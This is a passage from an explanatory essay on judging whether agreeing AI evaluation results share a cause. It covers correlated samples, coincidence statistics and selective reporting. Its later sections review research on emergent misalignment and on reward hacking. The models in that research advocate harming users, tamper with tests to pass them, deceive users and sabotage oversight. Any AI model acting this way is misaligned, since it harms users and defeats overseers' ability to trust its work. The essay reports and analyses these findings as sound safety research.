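The loss can be smaller. In SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found a median $\rho$ of only 0.034 within projects, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu advises estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on the same test, because one or two sources are too few to measure how much sources differ. The usual remedy, repeatedly resampling whole projects, gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Widening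 the intervals using a $\rho$ estimated from other systems' results raised both figures to about 95%.

A large number of records can therefore come from a very small sample. The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Beesetty warns that the 2,316 records in the study of Compositional Collapse come from only eight problem structures, repeated with different numbers and in different languages. Adding many more records of those eight structures would make the results for them more precise but would give little information about other kinds of maths problem.

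Results can also be grouped by model. The 703 pairs that Tieman and Markou compared came from only 38 models, so one unusual model could affect 37 results. The researchers resampled models rather than pairs to calculate their intervals. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard methods that allow for grouping. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

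Adding more models doesn't help much if their errors are highly correlated. As $n$ grows in a single group, the effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591 on their main set of estimation problems. Thirty such answers would be worth about 1.65 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

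Ignoring such correlations can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of responses, each rated by ten judge models, and ran two statistical tests on each sample. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair of responses as one observation. In 28% of the samples for one type of task, only the first test showed a significant difference.

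### When a few cases are enough

One clear transcript is enough to show that a failure can happen. A few cases may also be enough to find a cause if researchers can inspect that cause directly. In two of Beesetty's problems, for example, they could see that the translations were missing a clause.

A few cases can also be strong evidence of a shared cause if they match in detail on a very rare error. Suppose each team finds only one failure, and in both the model cites the same nonexistent court case, with the same parties and year. The researchers search 1,000 independent outputs from other models, on prompts where the citation would be equally relevant, and never find it. We can then be 95% confident that other models produce this citation on such prompts less than about 0.3% of the time.

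If a shared cause would make the second model repeat the citation half the time, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5/0.003, or about 167 to 1. That turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into about 42 to 1. By the $1/p$ rule, even a single match is strong evidence here because the error is so rare.

This calculation still requires a large sample of independent outputs without the error. Suppose the 1,000 outputs came from only 20 models, and each model either always produces the false citation or never does. The sample would then contain only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit on the base rate would be about 14%. The likelihood ratio could be as low as about 3.6 to 1, which would raise the same prior odds only to about even.

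## Which agreements get noticed and reported

All these calculations take the two studies as given. In practice, someone usually picks a pair of studies because they agree. The chance that some pair agrees can be high even when the chance for any particular pair is very low.

### Many chances to match

Johansen and Osman (2015), in *Coincidences*, describe a person who won $3.9 million in one lottery in October 1985 and $1.5 million in another the following February. A newspaper article put the odds at one in a trillion. James Hanley, who discussed the case, thought the article had given the odds of one particular person winning twice, when it should have given the odds of anyone, anywhere, doing so.

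*Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) summarises a 1989 account by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, in which coincidences are common because we would accept many different things as a match, we count near misses, and daily life offers a vast number of opportunities. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* gives their estimate that nearly 100,000 one-in-a-million events happen in the United States each year. That is roughly what we would expect if each of 250 million people had one opportunity a day for such an event.

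The birthday problem shows how fast the opportunities grow. Only 23 people are needed for an even chance that two share a birthday, and the same reasoning works for any set of categories. Suppose 20 studies each name one main failure, out of 100 equally likely ones. The second study differs from the first with probability 99/100, the third differs from both with probability 98/100, and so on. The probability that at least one pair matches is

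$$1 - \frac{99}{100} \times \frac{98}{100} \times \cdots \times \frac{81}{100} \approx 0.87$$

With 100 equally likely categories, two studies named in advance would match with probability 0.01. But 20 studies form 190 pairs, so we should expect 1.9 matching pairs by chance. *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013) reports a rule from one of Diaconis's lectures that with $C$ equally likely categories, about $1.2\sqrt{C}$ studies give an even chance of a match, which is 12 studies for 100 categories.

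Even fewer studies are needed if near matches count. Suppose the 100 failures are arranged in a circle with similar ones next to each other, and a reader also treats two neighbours as a match, such as "drops a condition" and "misreads a condition". Seven studies then give an almost even chance of at least one match.

Studies can also match in more than one respect. Kjellerstrand's *Coincidences II in Picat* gives Diaconis and Mosteller's formula for this case. It replaces $C$ with $1/\sum(1/c)$, where each $c$ is the number of categories for one attribute. If studies can match on the main failure (100 possibilities), the worst subject (50) or the condition that made things worse (50), the formula gives about 5.4 studies for an even chance of a match. An exact calculation gives a 54% chance among six.

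Matches among three studies are much rarer. Among 20 studies and 100 equally likely failures, the chance that three or more studies report the same one is about 10%. *birthday*, a function in the statistical language R, calculates this chance for any number of categories and any size of match.

A single pair of studies also has many chances to match. If we compare two studies on 15 independent features, and each feature matches by chance 5% of the time, the probability of at least one match is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 0.54. Reports of coincidences tend to leave out the features that didn't match. Johansen and Osman describe identical twins, separated at birth, who drove the same make of car, smoked the same brand of cigarettes, and had each married a Linda and then a Betty. They point out that the list omits the many things the brothers did not have in common.

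### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Selection can also happen before anyone compares two studies. Suppose two models each fail 30% of 1,000 tasks independently, so they share about 90 failures. If an evaluator keeps only those 90 tasks, both models will fail every task in the resulting test. Their agreement comes entirely from the choice of tasks. A third independent model with the same failure rate would fail only about 27 of the 90.

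The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went through a filter of this kind. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models before submitting them. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts, and 2,500 were in the final test after expert review. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design".

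Models outside the filter also did badly, so the filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. On the finished test, the four filter models in the published results scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Four others scored between 3.0% and 13.4%, two of them on the text-only questions. Most of the questions must therefore have been hard for models of that period in general, or were flawed.

A filter like this also raises the share of faulty questions. If 2% of 70,000 submitted questions had a wrong answer key, good models would appear to fail nearly all 1,400 of them. These would make up about 11% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Expert reviewers could remove some, but they didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, though not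 every disagreement means the key is wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models answered correctly while it was being built. Two studies that use it, or use separate tests built the same way, will therefore both find that models do badly. To find out how much of this agreement comes from the filter, an evaluator can test the same models on the excluded questions.

### Choices made while reading the results

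Looking only at failed runs usually makes a real agreement look stronger than it is. Half of Team A's 12 failures were dropped conditions, but if those failures came from 240 trials, the team saw dropped conditions cause failure in only 2.5% of trials. The teams also didn't check successful runs for dropped conditions. If models drop conditions in half of those runs too, the two studies agree on something that has little to do with failure.

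Looking only at failures can hide agreement between models. If an evaluator keeps only the tasks that at least one of two models failed, then whenever one model passed a task, the other must have failed it. Even unconnected models will then seem to fail different tasks. Tieman and Markou's measure of shared wrong answers uses a baseline that allows for this.

Choosing categories after reading the results can make two studies agree even if their failures have no shared cause. Suppose Team A's most common failure is ignoring a price change and Team B's is ignoring a customer's restriction. If someone combines the two as "drops a stated condition," the new category will rank first or tie for first in both studies. The same would happen with any two top failures, because combining a top category with another can't lower its count. Since the match is certain with or without a shared cause, it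 isn't evidence for one. The combined category may still be sensible, but the teams need new failures to test it.

The second study can also depend on the first. As in Beesetty's data, many failures may fit more than one category. If Team B had just read Team A's report, it could easily classify these failures as dropped conditions, which would create a match. But if Team B set out to test Team A's finding, and its graders didn't know what Team A had found, a match would be better evidence than one noticed afterwards.

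Evaluators have similar freedom when they set up a test. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers may adjust a prompt until they get the result they want and never report the prompts that failed. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of rival models and of benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers use. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims that a method is the best available, cites earlier research showing that the choice of datasets alone can make a large fraction of methods look best.

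### Small samples and striking results

Selective publication distorts results most when samples are small, because small samples produce extreme results more often. Suppose dropped conditions make up 30% of every model's failures in the long run. Many teams each classify ten failures and publish only if at least half are dropped conditions. About 15% of the teams will publish, and they will report an average rate of 54%. If each team had classified 100 failures, only about two teams in 100,000 would have published.

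Two published studies picked at random would also report exactly the same share 53% of the time, compared with 19% for two picked from all the studies the teams carried out. In this example, selective publication makes the failure look more common than it is and creates much of the agreement about it.

Selective publication can even make published studies agree on a failure that most models don't have. If 20 teams each test a different model for a failure that one model in ten has, about two teams will find it. If only those two publish, every published study will report the failure.

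*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which relates models' designs to their test scores, points out that noisier estimates are more likely to look large and so to attract emphasis. After it corrected for this, the average effects of three design choices on accuracy were only 0.015, 0.023 and 0.034, and others were close to zero.

### Selective reporting in AI evaluation

The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private versions of Meta's models there shortly before the company released Llama 4.

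This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. If the versions differed in quality, their scores would spread out more, but part of the top version's lead would be real.

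*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by developers as common.

Readers can rarely check reported results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. Both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 combinations. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. Without such details, a reader can't tell how many versions or prompts an evaluator tried.

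There is also evidence against widespread selective reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, compared models' abilities on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with those on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign that developers reported scores strategically or trained their models for particular tests. But a benchmark counted as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so the comparison could easily miss one company leaving out its own bad results.

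A missing score can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500. The strongest models now score so high on both tests that the results barely distinguish one model from another.

Most of this evidence concerns developers who want high scores, and it suggests they would underreport failures. Researchers outside the companies may have the opposite incentive, since a striking failure makes a more interesting paper than a model that works. The Chatbot Arena case doesn't show how often that incentive affects what they report, so the size of the bias in published reports of failures remains uncertain.

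### Whether it is rational to notice coincidences

Griffiths and Tenenbaum disagree with the view, which psychologists have often taken, that people's interest in coincidences is a sign of poor reasoning about chance. Meeting four people who were all born on 4 October seems much more remarkable than meeting four people with scattered birthdays, although each particular set of four dates is equally improbable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain the difference by comparing hypotheses. Some regular process, such as a club for people with the same birthday, would make the matching dates much more likely. If the club were equally likely to be for any date, the likelihood ratio would be 365³, or about 49 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measure the strength of a coincidence by the logarithm of this kind of ratio.

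*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to our current theory, but not always strongly enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. On this view, a coincidence is evidence, and noticing it can lead to a discovery. For example, in 1854 the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths in London were clustered around one water pump, which strengthened his suspicion that infected water spread the disease.

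Similar reasoning can also mislead people. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted where 537 bombs had landed. The counts were what one would expect from bombs falling at random. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately, and go wrong mainly by overestimating how plausible a new cause is.

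Johansen and Osman similarly argue that we notice coincidences because our minds search for causes. They define a coincidence as a surprising repetition that we attribute to chance only because we have found no more plausible explanation.

Diaconis and Mosteller's warning and Griffiths and Tenenbaum's defence are compatible, because a proper likelihood ratio accounts for all the patterns that would have attracted attention. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculate the probability of an observation under a regular process by averaging over the possible regularities. In the example with 15 features, suppose a shared cause would guarantee a match on one feature, equally likely to be any of the 15. If exactly one feature matches, the likelihood ratio is (1/15) ÷ 0.05, or about 1.3. If we had named that feature beforehand and looked at nothing else, the ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

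This calculation requires the results for all 15 features. A reader who is told only about the one that matched may reason sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the report left out the evidence against it.

### Correcting for the search

The first step is to count the comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold by that number. With 190 pairs of studies, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00026, so a match with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring is far from significant. The correction is strict and can miss real connections. An alternative is to compare the total number of matches with the number expected by chance. Among the 20 studies, five or more matching pairs would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the 100 failures are equally likely.

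Readers can also use the total number of matches to check their assumptions. If any two of the 20 studies had a 20% chance of a shared cause that guaranteed a match, shared causes alone would produce matches in about 38 of the 190 pairs. If a reader finds only two matching pairs, 20% was much too high for a typical pair, though a higher figure may be justified for two models from the same company.

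Often nobody knows how many comparisons people have made, because they forget the studies that didn't match and never see the unpublished ones. We can still calculate how many studies someone would have to look through before a match was likely to turn up by chance. If each pair of studies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, 38 studies, which form 703 pairs, will more likely than not include at least one match. A researcher could easily skim that many abstracts in a week.

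The second step is to decide in advance what will count as a match. Nautilus' *Chasing Coincidences* explains that a rare event has a tiny probability only if someone specified it beforehand. For Team A and Team B, this means writing down the categories, the rule for ambiguous transcripts and the required level of agreement before anyone compares the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers testing for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge publish, in advance, examples of results that would suggest a model is substantially riskier than expected.

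If someone has already noticed a match, it can be checked with fresh data. In the example with 15 features, a researcher could take the one that matched and check only that feature in new tests of the same two models. The chance of an accidental match then falls from 54% back to 5%, provided the new tests don't repeat the old questions. Fresh data can also come from the next model to be released, as the title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests. A researcher who fixes the analysis before that model comes out can't have chosen it to suit the model's results.

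Edmond Halley noticed a coincidence that later passed such a test. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, recounts how Halley saw in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Three cases were too few for any ordinary test of significance, and Halley had picked them out of a larger set because they matched. But he inferred that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return in about 1758. It reappeared in December 1758.

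## Tests that separate a shared cause from its rivals

Halley's prediction was a fair test because the rival explanations implied different outcomes. If the three earlier sightings had been of unrelated comets, astronomers would have had no reason to expect another on the same path in the year he named. Team A and Team B likewise need tests whose results would differ depending on whether a shared cause or a rival explanation is correct.

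### One observation for each rival

New failures from the same two models would show whether the teams' equal shares were sampling luck. They wouldn't show whether the cause is shared, because two models with separate but stable tendencies to drop conditions would also keep matching. The teams could test for a shared cause by changing something that should affect both failures if they have one, such as moving each condition from the start of the prompt to the end. If both failure rates fall and other models' rates don't, that favours a shared cause. If only the refund errors become rarer, separate causes are more likely.

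To test whether hard tasks explain the match, the teams can write versions of each task with one, three and five conditions, and give them to their two models and ten unrelated ones. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the teams' models should drop conditions about as often as the others at each level. A cause specific to the teams' models would make them drop conditions more often than the others at the same level. Someone should still read the transcripts, because two models can make different mistakes on the same input.

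The two teams can test for artefacts by exchanging tasks and graders. Two models, two sets of tasks and two graders give eight combinations. If the share of dropped conditions changes mainly with the grader, or mainly with the tasks, then that factor is producing much of the result. The exchange won't reveal a flaw that both teams share, so they also need a measure that neither has used. In the refund task, a program could compare the items refunded with the items the customer named, without any judge model. In a multiple-choice test, rotating the options provides a similar check.

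If many models show the same pattern, evaluators can keep one model from each family and see whether the agreement remains. If it disappears, the cause may be real but narrow, such as a fault that a few related models inherited.

The prediction that the teams fix in advance guards against selective noticing only if it doesn't also follow from the rival explanations. "Dropped conditions will come first again" is a poor choice if they come first in most studies. A much better prediction is that both models will drop conditions at least twice as often as the median of ten other models.

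### Why changing the cause is a stronger test

None of these tests changes the suspected cause itself. Suppose every model whose developer rewards short answers drops conditions. Those developers may also buy data from the same supplier, so an observer can't easily tell whether the reward or the data is responsible. An experimenter can train two copies of one model that differ only in the reward. If the copies behave differently, the data can't be the reason.

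With two evaluations, the experimenter has to check both failure patterns. If removing the reward reduces the dropped conditions in maths but does not change the refund errors, the reward explains only one team's result. The experiment also needs a comparison change to training of similar size, because almost any retraining alters a model somewhat. It needs a general test of ability too, because a damaged model may make fewer errors of one kind only because it fails in other ways.

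A second paper titled *Position*, by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), distinguishes evidence about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why the behaviour happens. For claims about why, it requires both an intervention and tests of other explanations.

### Emergent misalignment: the first finding and its replications

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). When training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, researchers call it emergent misalignment. *Emergent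 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so training on insecure code alone wasn't enough to produce the effect.

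The second comparison now looks less clear-cut. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after training on the teaching version, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind. In a smaller Qwen model, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the original order.

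The basic effect has held up in many other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it by training GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same fields didn't cause it. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, in this case giving wrong answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

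However, it isn't universal. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. They expressed each increase in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average was 0.565 for the most susceptible model and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because their training method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

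Low rates of misaligned answers also need careful interpretation. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd data, and it gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice may therefore be partly due to the oddness of the data.

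### The search for one internal cause

Several groups then asked whether different bad datasets act through the same mechanism inside a model. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. They selected 1,000 of its 2.1 million features, all of which had become more active after the bad training, and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the activations or subtracting it.

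The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose in every misaligned model they examined, whether trained on code or advice.

Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As Wang and colleagues describe it, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations in aligned and misaligned answers, which gives a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly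 above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended these results in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by steering single features in four open models. Steering produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

These experiments show that the features can control misbehaviour in a finished model, but they don't show that the bad training worked through them. Nadaf tested this more directly by identifying a small group of "persona" directions before any bad training, then removing them from the activations throughout the training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced misalignment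 in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random direction of the same size produced none.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, though it comes from a single model. Removing them also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the training was meant to teach, so it may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. That would be a less specific effect than blocking the spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour.

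*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that a single direction carries misalignment for all datasets. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The paper gives no rate for removing a random direction, so the rise might be a side effect of disturbing the model. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a single direction for all datasets.

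Data format may explain part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the effect shrank by 52.5% on average. The datasets with very similar directions also shared a question-and-answer format. A common mechanism is therefore well supported for bad advice but less certain for insecure code. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test the competing explanations against each other, because each rests on different data, models and training methods.

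### Models that game their tests

The evidence about test-gaming is less settled. Coding models in reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for passing tests, and they may learn to pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites three separate reports from 2025 of models tampering with tests, one from a team led by Baker, one from a team led by MacDiarmid, and one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer reports that agents asked to fix a bug sometimes copied the published fix.

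Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, but these reports can't show that it is responsible. If nearly all strong coding models go through reinforcement learning, there are few comparable models without it. The test environment could also be the cause. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a carelessly prepared copy of a software project may still contain later changes, including the solution. Two studies that used such copies could both report cheating because both had left the answer where the models could find it.

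Some experiments have varied the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of programming task. One copy had a weak grader that didn't catch changes to the tests, and by the end of training it was cheating about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never attempted to cheat. Since both copies went through reinforcement learning, the difference came from the weak grader rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

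Khalifa and colleagues built a number puzzle in which a model can find the right sum, rewrite the test, or change the puzzle to an easier one. The reward depended only on passing the test, but the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After that, several of them learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated 96% of the time. In three small models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples each time, cheating began later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

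A weak reward was therefore not enough for most of these models, and a few bad examples from another model made a large difference. If the models in two reports of test-gaming learned from the same teacher model, the shared cause might be the teacher's habits, and reinforcement learning might only have amplified them. Outsiders don't know enough about the training data of the leading commercial models to tell whether this happened.

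Test-gaming may itself cause broader misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect. Their cheating models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but were more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

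### When one cause looks like two

One cause can produce different patterns of failure, so a mismatch between two studies doesn't rule out a shared cause. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in all of the misaligned models they examined. Yet those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

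The form of cheating varied in the puzzle experiment too. One Qwen model, which went straight to reinforcement learning, always changed the puzzle's target number. A larger one, which was first trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Both models learned under the same exploitable reward, but a study that counted only rewritten tests would have missed the first model's cheating.

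Models with equal failure rates can still differ in this way. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour.

This makes a shared cause hard to refute, and a hypothesis that fits any pattern can't be tested. If Team A and Team B suspect that a reward for short answers is the cause, they should predict in advance the signs already suggested, which are skipped working in maths and skipped checks in refund tasks. An agent that made all its checks and still refunded the wrong item would then count against their hypothesis.

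### When a fix misses the origin

An intervention can also suppress a failure without acting on its cause. Wang and colleagues briefly trained a GPT-4o model on correct health advice after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, although a lack of health advice had not caused the misalignment.

The failure may also remain but go undetected by the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have thought the ordinary conversations had solved the problem.

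An apparent fix can also have a trivial explanation. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

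The result also depends on how researchers intervene. Nadaf reports that misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when other researchers steered a model away from a persona direction during training instead of removing the direction. So a suspected cause may still be the right one even if a fix aimed at it fails or backfires.

### The experiment that would help the two teams most

Suppose Team A and Team B have checked each other's labels and are satisfied that both models do drop conditions. In the earlier calculation, the odds of a shared cause versus separate causes after such a check were 2 to 3, which is a 40% probability of a shared cause. Suppose also that there is a 20% probability that the cause is a reward for short answers, which both developers used in the last stage of training, and a 20% probability that it is some other shared cause.

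The most informative experiment would be to repeat that stage of training with and without the reward. For each model, researchers would run both versions from a copy saved just before the stage, keeping everything else the same. They would then give both teams' tests to all four resulting models, without telling the graders which model was which. If the reward is the shared cause, both failures should appear in the models trained with it and not in the others.

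The table compares this experiment with three others, using invented probabilities for each result.

| Result | Probability if the cause is shared | Probability if the causes are separate | Probability of a shared cause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New graders confirm both failures | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Asking for longer answers reduces both failures | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| In a dozen other models, the two failure rates rise and fall together | 70% | 35% | 57% |
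| Both failures appear only in the models trained with the reward | 42.5% | 5% | 85% |

The 42.5% is the average of 80% if the reward is the shared cause and 5% if the shared cause is something else. Repeating the training is the most informative experiment because separate causes would rarely produce the predicted result. Asking for longer answers takes far less compute, but it may help a model keep track of conditions regardless of why it dropped them. Repeating the training avoids this problem because it tests whether the failures arise at the suspected point in training.

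A negative result would be less decisive. Without the predicted pattern, the probability of a shared cause would fall from 40% to about 29%, because the models might still share some other cause. The researchers should repeat each training run several times, since chance differences between runs could produce or hide the pattern.

For commercial models, only the developers have the saved copies this experiment needs. The teams could run a similar experiment on an open model, which might show that a reward for short answers can cause both failures. They would still need the developers' training records to find out whether it caused them in the two models they tested.
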